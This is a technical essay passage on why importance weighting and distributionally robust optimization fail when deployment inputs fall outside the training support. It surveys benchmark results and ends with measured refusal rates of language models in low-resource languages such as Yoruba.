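An estimate that is too low can still lead to the right model. Fang and colleagues show this with a small classification problem. Four squares form a two-by-two grid, and all the points in a square are the same color, red or blue. Training covers only the two squares on the left, with red on top and blue below, while deployment covers all four. In one version, the right side has the same colors as the left, and in the other the colors are reversed, like a checkerboard. They trained a classifier with dynamic importance weighting, using 200 training points and one point from each of the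 four squares to estimate the weights. It did very well in the first version but very poorly in the second, where by their analysis its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

The two versions have the same left-hand data and the same correct weights. A method that trains on those data and extends the pattern to the right in the simplest way learns a horizontal boundary in both. The developer cannot tell from the left-hand data which version applies.

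Other theoretical bounds also stop being useful when the supports no longer overlap. A standard result in domain adaptation limits a classifier's error on new data to its error on old data plus two more terms, one of which measures how easily the two sets of data can be separated. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, a 2025 paper on learning from graphs, notes that without overlap this term reaches its maximum and adds 1 to the bound. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound then rules out no error rate. This kind of bound needs overlap to provide a guarantee, but transfer can succeed without overlap, as it did in the first version of the four squares. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that overlap is necessary for successful transfer.

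### Repairing importance weighting with new data

Fang and colleagues propose a repair, generalized importance weighting. It starts from a small set of deployment examples with correct outputs attached and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network briefly on the original data and use its internal features to describe each example.
2. Fit a boundary around the region of feature space that the training data occupy.
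3. Sort the deployment examples into those inside the boundary and those outside it.
4. Use the ones inside to compute importance weights for the training data, and train directly on the ones outside.

The new objective equals the true deployment loss in all four cases if the sorting is correct. In experiments, it generally beat the other importance-weighting methods. In one experiment, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones after training on the digits 0 to 3, and the correction used two labeled examples of each digit from 0 to 9. For the company, the last step would mean training on labeled Yoruba requests, which adds data and so is no longer only reweighting under the definition used here.

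*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) reports results that can be used to compare the benefit of the weights with the benefit of the new data. Its classifiers learn from pairs of datasets in which only the proportion of positive examples is known. They had 5,000 examples from the training distribution and 100 to 300 from a test distribution with a different support.

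| Image dataset | Training data only | With new data, unweighted | With new data and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 58.8% | 73.9% | 74.8% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.6% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

On digits, adding the new data raised accuracy by 15 points, and reweighting raised it by one more point. On CIFAR-10, neither made much difference, because the model trained without new data already did about as well on the new inputs as the models trained with it.

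Other methods replace the missing data with an assumption. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) is about the extreme case where the training and test supports don't overlap, and gives the example of a language model trained only on English, which may fail on French queries. Its method divides the training data into concentric rings, learns how a model's parameters change from one ring to the next, and forecasts the parameters for data further out. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the last ring.

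### Rare situations and absent ones

If the uncertainty set is a KL ball, the company cannot get around the limit by making the set bigger. A larger radius covers increasingly rare situations, but never situations absent from training.

Take an event with probability $p$ in training, such as a message being in Swahili, and ask how large the radius must be for the ball to include a distribution in which the event has probability one half. The cheapest way to get there is to multiply the event's probability by $0.5/p$ and everything else by $0.5/(1-p)$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these weights under the new distribution:

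$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{p} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{1-p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

The table gives this divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, next to two other divergences. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Probability in training | KL | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 0.49 |
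| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 125,000 | 0.50 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.50 |

KL divergence grows slowly as an event becomes rarer in training. Raising an event's probability from one in a trillion to 50% gives a divergence of only 13.1 nats, and a KL ball of radius 1.6 covers a jump in Swahili from 1% of messages to 50%. But if the training data contains no Yoruba, no finite radius covers a deployment where even one message in a million is in Yoruba.

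A large radius has its own drawback. Moving all the probability onto an event of probability $p$ requires a radius of $-\log p$, so a ball of radius 6.2 also contains distributions made up entirely of any 0.2% of the training distribution. A company that wants protection against a one-in-a-million event taking over half its traffic must therefore also train for those distributions, including one that consists of its worst-labeled examples. It still might not get the protection, because developers usually center the ball on their sample, and no finite radius then covers an event missing from that sample.

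Kuhn and colleagues give a general rule: whether a divergence excludes situations absent from training depends on how fast its function $\phi$ grows for large weights. If $\phi(t)/t$ goes to infinity, as it does for KL and chi-square, any probability on an absent situation makes the divergence infinite. The uncertainty set is then support-restricted, meaning that none of its members gives probability to anything absent from the training distribution. CVaR's set is also support-restricted because its $\phi$ is infinite above the cap, and group DRO's is because every mixture of the training groups stays inside their combined support.

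If $\phi(t)/t$ levels off as $t$ grows, the divergence stays finite even when probability moves onto situations absent from training. This is true of total variation, and of KL with the two distributions swapped. Moving half the probability onto something new gives a swapped KL of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. But Kuhn and colleagues note that research on DRO often uses a restricted version of the sets these divergences define, with an extra condition that excludes absent situations. So readers can't always tell from the name of a divergence whether the set is support-restricted.

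### A set that includes situations without data

Suppose the company uses an unrestricted total variation ball with a radius of 0.1. The worst case moves 0.1 of the probability from English, where the loss is lowest, to wherever the loss is highest. Leaving tool use aside, the first assistant's loss is highest on Swahili, so its worst-case loss is $0.126 - 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.206$. The second assistant's loss is highest on Yoruba, so its worst-case loss is $0.126 - 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.316$.

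This objective does favor the safe assistant, which no support-restricted set can do. But to calculate it, the company has to know the loss on Yoruba requests, and it has no data on that. It could assume the highest loss possible, but then both assistants get the same score again. (Some uncertainty sets reach new inputs that resemble the training examples, which at least gives a developer something to compute the loss on.)

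The same difficulty is well documented in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In robust reinforcement learning, the agent practices in a training environment to learn a policy that does well in the worst of a set of similar environments. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove that no algorithm can do this efficiently in general when the set is defined by total variation distance. They attribute this to support shift, which means that the worst environment can lead the agent into states it never reaches in training.

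The proof uses an environment with two states and three time steps. The agent starts in the good state, where it receives a reward of 1 per step, and in training it always stays there. It receives no reward in the bad state. From the bad state, one of two actions is more likely than the other to lead back to the good state, but the agent never learns which because it never visits the bad state in training. In the worst deployment environment, it moves to the bad state with probability $\rho$, the radius of the set.

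Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1, and under the training environment's rules the better action leads back with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. An agent that guesses will choose wrongly half the time, which lowers its expected reward by $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.03$ per episode. After a million episodes it is still guessing, so the loss per episode is still 0.03. Lu and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's return, both in the worst environment. For episodes of $H$ steps, they prove that total regret over $K$ episodes grows at least in proportion to $\rho H K$.

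Similarly, an agent that practices payments in a simulator where transfers never fail gets no experience of handling a failed one, however long it practices.

Making the bad state merely possible doesn't help much. Lu and colleagues point out that if the agent reaches it in training with probability $2^{-H}$, it needs exponentially many episodes to learn anything about it. With $H = 30$ steps, that is about a billion episodes for each expected visit. Access to the missing states removes the difficulty, either through a simulator that can start the agent anywhere or through an existing dataset that covers them.

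Without such data, they need an assumption. They suppose that the worst state has a value of zero, the lowest possible, no matter what the agent does. One way for this to be true is a fail-state, such as a crash after which the agent can earn nothing more. The worst environment then always sends its share $\rho$ of the probability to a state where there is nothing to learn. The worst-case value over the total variation ball becomes

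$$(1-\rho) \times \text{the worst-case value over weights of at most } \tfrac{1}{1-\rho}$$

These are the same capped weights as in CVaR, with $\alpha = 1-\rho$, and they apply only to states the agent can reach in training. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm whose data requirements grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

The assumption fits a robot that breaks when it falls. It fits the company's case badly, because the assistant can still respond well to a Yoruba request, and the goal is to get it to do so. The assumption also fails in the two-state example, because the agent can recover from the bad state.

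Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, extend the analysis to several agents that learn at the same time. They too prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes under total variation, and they also assume fail-states to get a positive result. They don't need this assumption for KL sets, because the worst case stays within the states that training can reach, but for the same reason the guarantee doesn't cover any other state. Their bound on the data needed for KL also grows in inverse proportion to the smallest positive transition probability, so rare events increase the data required even when they are inside the support.

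### A new sentence with familiar features

A good objection to this argument is that whether a situation is absent from training depends on how one describes it. A Yoruba request to empty a client's account may be new as text but produce much the same pattern of activity inside the network as an English request for the same thing. If the model's behavior depends on that pattern, the safety data may already cover the request. Ivanova's work on refusal directions, described earlier, gives some reason to think that languages share such features.

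Chen and colleagues make a version of this argument for *Mandoline*. A new language can reduce every training weight to zero, as the new timestamps did in the earlier example. If the language doesn't affect the model's loss, weighting only by what the user wants gives the correct answer.

To state this precisely, let $z$ be the features of an input, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in deployment. Then

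$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(x),y)] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

if two conditions hold. The features must overlap, so that $p(z)$ is above zero wherever $q(z)$ is. And the expected loss for given features must be the same in training and deployment. The second condition is met if the model's output depends only on $z$ and the correct behavior for a given $z$ is the same in both places.

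This doesn't contradict the proof at the start of the section, which needs two models that agree throughout training and disagree on Yoruba. No such pair exists if the features are fixed, every model must base its output on them, and the features of each Yoruba request also occur in training. Two models that agree on the training features must then agree on the Yoruba request too. The guarantee comes from the features, which the company mostly inherits from pretraining. But safety training usually adjusts the whole network, including the layers that compute the features, and the safety data don't constrain what those layers do with Yoruba.

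Training and deployment data can fail to overlap in a network's features even when the difference between them is irrelevant to the task. In another of Fang and colleagues' experiments, a small network learned to recognize digits from red examples only and was then tested on red, green and blue ones. Color doesn't affect which digit a shape represents, so the correct answer for a given shape never changed. Only their repaired method, which trained on a few green and blue digits, learned filters that used all three color channels. The other methods did not, including dynamic importance weighting, which computes its weights from the network's own losses or features. A language model pretrained on some Yoruba starts from a much better position than this network, which was trained without any green digits.

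The second condition can fail even when the overlap is perfect. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the feature is whether the second sentence uses only words from the first. Pairs with this feature occur in both the source and the target dataset. In the source, the second sentence fails to follow in only 1.7% of these pairs. In the target, it fails to follow in half of them, as with "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer", so the same feature no longer indicates the same answer.

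Chen and colleagues considered this so difficult that they first moved 1% of the target data into the source. Even then, weighting on that feature alone misestimated the model's accuracy by 16.9 percentage points. Adding features for sentence structure, likely negative answers and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and then adding the output of a standard importance-weighting classifier reduced it to 0.6. Good features can evidently make a large difference, but in this test the source already included some target data.

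Meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. A coarse description, such as "a request about money", makes overlap easy but groups requests that need different responses. A more detailed description separates those requests, but if it includes the language, the Yoruba request is outside the support again. The company needs a description that includes everything relevant to the right response and nothing else, and it must choose that description without having seen the new situations.

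It can check overlap only partly. Once it has some Yoruba messages, it can test whether their features fall inside the region the training data occupy, as in the second and third steps of Fang and colleagues' repair. But boundaries in a space with thousands of dimensions are rough estimates. Fang and colleagues also caution that standard tests for distribution shift can't show whether the support has changed, because they come out positive either way.

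Unlabeled messages help even less with the second condition. Kumagai and colleagues note that identifying the type of shift from unlabeled data is generally difficult or impossible. A Yoruba message with familiar features looks the same whether or not the usual response to those features is right for it. To find out, the company needs Yoruba requests for which someone has worked out the correct response, and it could then also train on those requests.

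## What reweighting has achieved on known and on new groups

If the training data include every group a model will be used on, reweighting can cut the error on the group where the model does worst by more than half. For groups missing from the data, researchers have mostly found reweighting no better than ordinary training.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a set of images they made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set have water behind them, so the background usually but not always matches the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the network misclassified about 3% of test images overall, but 40% of those in its worst group.

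They ran the same comparison on two other datasets. In CelebA, a network identifies hair color in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in each test set.

| Dataset | Training settings | ERM | Group DRO |
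|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, all the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, including the smallest groups, so group DRO has hardly any loss left to put weight on. Sagawa and colleagues restored its effect with regularization, here meaning changes that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One was a penalty on large parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as usual. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a small number of passes through the data.

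Regularization alone made accuracy worse on the small groups of images. A network that can't fit every training image has to get some wrong, and ERM leaves those errors where they raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by only about 1 to 3 points.

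All three tests use data within the support of the training distribution. For example, every combination of bird and background in the Waterbirds test set also occurs in training.

### Why large networks blunt the weights

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models the weights have no effect on the result of training. The proof covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a step to lower the weighted loss, which includes importance weighting and most forms of distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

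The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model, whose output is $\theta \cdot x$ for parameters $\theta$ and input $x$. With the squared loss, each training step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\, x_i\,\big(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\big)$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step adds some multiple of every training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. So the parameters can only reach points that equal the starting point plus a combination of training inputs. If no training input is a combination of the others, exactly one of these points fits all the examples. Any weights that bring the training error to zero must lead there.

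Suppose the company's model has three features, which mark English, Swahili and a request for something harmful, in that order. It trains on two examples, a harmful English request $(1,0,1)$ and a harmful Swahili one $(0,1,1)$, and the correct output for both is 1, meaning "refuse". A harmful Yoruba request has only the third feature, $(0,0,1)$. With all parameters starting at zero and a step size of 0.5, training gives the following outputs.

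| Training | English | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| One step, 90% of the weight on Swahili | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Until both examples fit, either weighting | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

After one step, the extra weight has brought the Swahili output closer to the correct one than equal weights would, and left the English output further away. By the end of training, these differences have disappeared. The Yoruba output also differs for a while (after a second step it is 0.63 with equal weights and 0.55 with unequal weights), but it ends up the same under both.

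Zhai and colleagues compared ERM, importance weighting and group DRO on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. All three methods arrived at the same parameters. They also prove that, in neural networks, the difference between a reweighted model's output and ERM's shrinks toward zero on every input as the layers widen. If regularization is weak enough that the training loss ends up below $\varepsilon$, the outputs still differ by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With the logistic loss, which is common in classification, the parameters grow forever because the loss can always fall a little further. But in a linear model, the parameters' direction, which determines the predicted classes, still converges to the same classifier whatever the training examples' weights.

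The proof assumes a linear or extremely wide network that is trained indefinitely, and real networks can behave differently. On Waterbirds with standard settings, group DRO and ERM both classified every training image correctly, yet group DRO was 17 points better on the worst test group. On CelebA the two did equally well, as the theorem suggests. Developers also often fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data, so the training loss may stay high enough for the example weights to matter.

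### How much data the weights leave

Large weights also shrink the effective sample size, introduced earlier for importance weighting. If the losses on different examples are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average with weights that sum to 1 has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$. A plain average of $n$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

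Suppose the company raises its 100 Swahili examples, out of 10,000, to half the total weight. Each Swahili example then has weight $0.5/100$ and each of the others $0.5/9900$, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.5^2/100 + 0.5^2/9900} = 396$$

Raising a small group of $m$ examples to half the total weight always leaves an effective sample size of a little under $4m$. For the 56 waterbirds on land, that is about 221, compared with the original 4,795 images. For a group with one example it is about 4, and a group with no examples can't be reweighted at all. The formula measures noise in the average loss and doesn't predict a trained network's accuracy, but small groups do generalize worse. In Sagawa and colleagues' strongly regularized group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest.

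### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison, SubpopBench, in *Change is Hard*. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In their main results, the methods had no labels for attributes such as background or gender, so Group DRO had to use the classes, such as waterbird and landbird, as its groups.

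Even so, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 68.3% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 74.7% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. On MultiNLI it was slightly worse than ERM. The best average scores came from methods that train the whole network normally and then retrain only its last layer, the classifier, on balanced data. One of them reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ERM.

Yang and colleagues then balanced the two parts of the network separately. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in points, for different kinds of shift.

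| Part trained on balanced data | Misleading correlation | Rare attribute | Rare class | Attribute absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layers that compute features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| The final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing helps a lot when the network has learned good features but the classifier uses them badly, for example by relying too much on the background. It doesn't help with attributes that are missing from the training data.

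Part of a robust method's benefit can also come from how its developer picks the final model. When Yang and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the highest overall accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was on average 15.0 points below that of the best available checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class reduced that loss to 1.8 points and required no attribute labels. Models with better worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower precision on the worst class, meaning that a larger share of their positive answers were wrong, which could outweigh the gain in a medical test.

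### Math problems and human preferences

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applied group DRO to language models that learn by attempting math problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, works as follows:

1. Sort the problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right.
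2. Keep a running average of the loss in each bin.
3. Multiply the learning signal from each problem by a weight that grows exponentially with its bin's average loss.
4. Move problems to other bins as the model improves.

They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 problems and compared the results with those from GRPO, a common method that treats all problems alike. They measured pass@8, the share of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers is correct.

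| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.7% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 9.0% |

These gains are substantial, although each number comes from the best checkpoint of its run. Most of the test problems were math questions with answers that a program can check. The models had not seen these problems but had trained on the same kind, so the problems lie inside the training support on any reasonable description. The exception is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where average accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.3 points. The method gives no guarantee for science questions because they were not one of the groups. Better general reasoning could explain the improvement.

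The weights may not be essential. In a separate version, Panaganti and colleagues weighted all problems equally but gave harder ones more attempts, keeping the average number of attempts per problem the same. The gains were about as large, between 9.2% and 10.6%.

Xu and colleagues tested whether DRO helps when users' preferences differ from those in the training data. They modified direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Their KL version gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. Another version uses a Wasserstein uncertainty set and penalizes the model if small changes to the data would change its loss.

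In one test, a small model was trained on preferences that mostly favored responses expressing fear, with a little weight on anger. As the evaluation shifted toward anger, DPO's score dropped sharply, while the scores of both robust versions stayed stable. This shift changes which response is correct for familiar prompts, but it stays within the support of the training data because Xu and colleagues generated the labels at random, with the higher-scoring response more likely to be preferred. Either response could therefore have been marked as preferred in training, so reweighting the pairs can imitate a population with different preferences.

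The same reasoning applies to a second test, in which reward models scored the models on five criteria, such as honesty and coherence. Training had not used three of the five. Both robust versions beat DPO on all of them. Those three criteria were new, but the requests came from the same kind of data, and criteria such as honesty and truthfulness probably favor many of the same responses.

A third test used a public leaderboard with tasks further from the training data, such as mathematics and following precise instructions. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 on instruction following with the best KL setting, compared with 0.62 under DPO. With another KL setting, it scored 0.24 on mathematics, compared with 0.03 under DPO. On multistep reasoning, however, the KL versions scored between 0.34 and 0.36, below DPO's 0.44. The comparison has no scores from before preference training, so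 the KL version may have taught the model more than DPO did, or just damaged less of what it already knew.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, continue this line of work with KL, chi-square and Wasserstein sets. They report better results than earlier methods on the emotion and multi-criteria tests and, without further training, on a different preference dataset. They illustrate the problem with a population of users whose preferences lie in a separate region from those in the training data. Their KL and chi-square sets exclude such a population at any radius, so good performance on the other dataset must come from overlap between the two datasets or from how the model happens to generalize.

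None of these tests involves a language or tool that the fine-tuning data lacked.

### New cameras, hospitals and users

Tests on groups absent from training have a longer history in image recognition. Researchers call this problem domain generalization, where a domain is a source of data such as one hospital. *WILDS* (2020) collects datasets with realistic shifts of this kind:

- A model learns to identify 182 animal species from over 200 automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from other cameras.
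- A model learns to detect tumors in tissue from some hospitals and has to do so for others.
- A model learns to predict star ratings from the reviews of 5,008 customers, and the test reviews come from new customers.

*WILDS* also includes tests on known groups, such as detecting toxic comments that mention particular religions, and some that combine the two.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced another benchmark, DomainBed, because earlier comparisons had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. The paper compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. Many of the improvements over ERM that earlier papers had reported may therefore have come from uneven comparisons.

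Zhai and colleagues write that importance weighting and DRO usually failed to improve on ERM on both benchmarks, even with early stopping. So the problem on these datasets is not limited to networks that fit their training data perfectly.

Whether a new camera falls outside the support of the training data is debatable. If all the cameras were picked at random from the same region, a new one is another draw from the same process. But group DRO with cameras as groups guarantees performance only on mixtures of the training cameras, and a camera with a different angle and vegetation isn't such a mixture. Group DRO might also train heavily on a camera that is hard for a reason no other camera shares, such as a dirty lens.

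SubpopBench has more direct evidence, because three of its datasets contain test groups with no training images. On ImageNetBG, which changes the backgrounds of familiar objects, ERM scored 76.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 76.4%. On NICO++, where some combinations of object and setting are missing from training, the scores were 35.0% and 31.1%, a difference within the variation between ERM's own runs. On Living17, which tests new types within each class of animal, group DRO did better, at 31.1% against ERM's 27.7%. Fixed class weights made no difference there, probably because the classes were equally common. Group DRO had no training signal for the new animals, though it could have improved the features in a way that happened to suit them.

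Methods that add examples designed to resemble the missing domains have done better on some of these benchmarks, and a later section covers them.

### Finding out where the loss comes from

A developer who sees a model do worse in deployment would like to know whether reweighting could help. Cai and colleagues designed their three-part decomposition, described earlier, for this purpose. They call it DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. To use it, one has to choose the shared distribution $S$ on which to compare training and deployment. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the two input densities, they set

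$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is large only where both densities are. As with importance weighting, a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from deployment inputs can supply the weights. The inputs that confuse it are the ones common in both places.

Take the traffic from the earlier example, 40% English, 10% French, 30% Swahili and 20% Yoruba. The shared distribution comes out as 83% English, 14% French, 3% Swahili and no Yoruba. For the assistant that is unsafe in Yoruba, the expected loss rises from 0.126 in training to 0.74 in deployment. If the right responses haven't changed, the decomposition is

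$$0.614 = \underbrace{0.026}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{0.588}_{\text{rare or absent inputs}}$$

The last term is the largest, but it doesn't show how much of the problem reweighting could fix. Swahili adds 0.24 to it and Yoruba adds 0.40, but the company can reweight only Swahili. English and French lower the term. To separate the part that reweighting could fix, the company has to check which deployment inputs have any counterpart in training.

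Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on the employment model that was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a change in how people's characteristics relate to their employment. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to have more education. When they added it to the West Virginia records and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Reweighting by the original characteristics would not have added this missing information.

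They also trained models on samples with too many young people, then tested them on the general population. When the training data contained nobody over 25, accuracy was 66%, and DISDE attributed most of the drop to the last term. There were no older people to reweight, but a model trained on new data from all ages reached 73%. When older people were present but underrepresented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The training sets differed, so these results don't show that reweighting beats new data.

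The last example from Cai and colleagues uses satellite images from *WILDS*. The model learns to recognize land use from images taken before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 or later. They compared ERM with a domain-adversarial neural network, which sees unlabeled test images during training and learns features that make them hard to tell apart from training images. The network did no better than ERM overall. DISDE showed that less of the network's loss than of ERM's came from unfamiliar features, but more came from features whose relation to the correct label had changed, so two images from different years could look alike to the network and still need different labels.

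### What measured traits leave out

Social scientists have tested reweighting on experiments repeated in several laboratories, where they can compare one laboratory's reweighted result with another's actual result. The laboratories often find effects of different sizes, perhaps because their participants differ in age or education. If so, reweighting one laboratory's data to match another's participants should bring the two results together.

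In *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) used reweighting to test how much differences in participants' measured traits explained the disagreement between several behavioral experiments and their replications. These differences explained little of it. In some cases the data were too noisy to tell whether unmeasured factors mattered, but in others there was strong evidence that they did. They also note that reweighting can't work unless the two studies' participants overlap in their traits. If the original study included women and the replication had none, no statistical method can estimate how much of the discrepancy comes from that difference.

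In a larger analysis, *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) reached a similar conclusion from 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, they used one site's data to predict a range for the other's result, after adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education and political views. These ranges should have contained the actual result 95% of the time, but did so less often. Sometimes they did worse than ranges calculated without the adjustment, because adjusting made the predictions look more certain than they were.

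But the same data also had a more useful pattern. The size of the shift in measured traits predicted how large the unexplained remainder could be. To measure the visible shift, Jin and colleagues take the difference between the two sites' averages for each of $L$ traits, scale it by the trait's variance and combine the results:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[X_\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[X_\ell]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_P(X_\ell)}}$$

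The visible shift is the root mean square of the differences in traits, so differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations give a shift of about 0.22. The unexplained shift in the effect is also measured in standard deviations, and in most comparisons it was smaller than the visible shift. Ranges that used the visible shift as a limit on the unexplained shift were reliable, and much narrower than ranges that assumed the worst possible unseen shift, as DRO does.

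They explain this with a model in which many small, random changes affect the population, so measured and unmeasured traits tend to shift by similar amounts. They don't expect the rule to hold when someone changes the population on purpose, for example by recruiting students for one study and only middle-aged people for the next. Launching an assistant in a new language or connecting it to a payment system is also a deliberate change. When existing users change gradually, a company might use the rule to judge roughly how wrong its reweighted estimates could be.

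### Does pretraining already contain everything?

Modern language models learn from so much text that few situations may be new to them. Something that occurs once in every billion words appears about 10,000 times in a collection of ten trillion words. The limits of reweighting might hardly matter if pretraining covers nearly everything.

Some evidence suggests that broader pretraining helps. Yang and colleagues started from image models pretrained on three datasets of increasing size, and worst-group accuracy improved consistently as the datasets grew. This fits Zhai and colleagues' theory, in which the final model depends on the training examples and the starting parameters but not on the weights given to those examples. For that reason, they recommend pretraining on large datasets.

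Larger collections could help because they include more images of the rare groups, or because their variety leads to features that also work for groups missing from the collections. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. To do so, researchers would have to remove images resembling the test groups from the pretraining data and retrain the model.

Pretraining also has gaps, since it can't include a payment tool that a bank builds next year. Covering the inputs in pretraining doesn't guarantee the right behavior either. The language network that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on MultiNLI had already learned from a large amount of text, which surely included the word "never" in many roles. It still learned to treat the word as a sign of contradiction, because that worked on most of the fine-tuning examples.

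The same distinction matters for safety. Pretraining on Yoruba text teaches a model to predict what Yoruba speakers write. Some speakers refuse to help with theft and others agree, and the pretraining loss is lowest when the model predicts each response as often as it occurs in the text. Only the safety data mark refusal as correct, and the company's safety data contain no Yoruba.

Pretraining may still help refusals carry over from English to Yoruba, but only experiments can show how often they do.

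## Safety behavior in languages missing from safety training

Refusals carry over only in part to low-resource languages, those with little text on the web. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused harmful requests about half as often in these languages as in high-resource ones. The study classed ten languages as high-resource because each made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and six as low-resource because each made up less than 0.1%. In the seven languages in between, the models refused 78.9% of harmful requests. The table breaks the results down by model and also shows results for Yoruba, one of the six low-resource languages.

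| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Yoruba, harmful | Yoruba, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 43.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 66.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 20.8% | 9.8% |

Across the low-resource languages, the models refused only about 10% of harmless requests, so the typical failure was to answer everything. In Yoruba, however, Qwen2.5 refused harmless requests nearly as often as harmful ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful.

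A language's share of the web is at best a rough guide to its share of the safety data, so some of the six languages may have been rare in safety training rather than absent. The prompts came from Google Translate, so some may have read oddly to a native speaker. Another language model labeled each response as a refusal or not. People who checked 600 of these labels agreed with 92.5% of them, and most of the errors were answers labeled as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower than reported.

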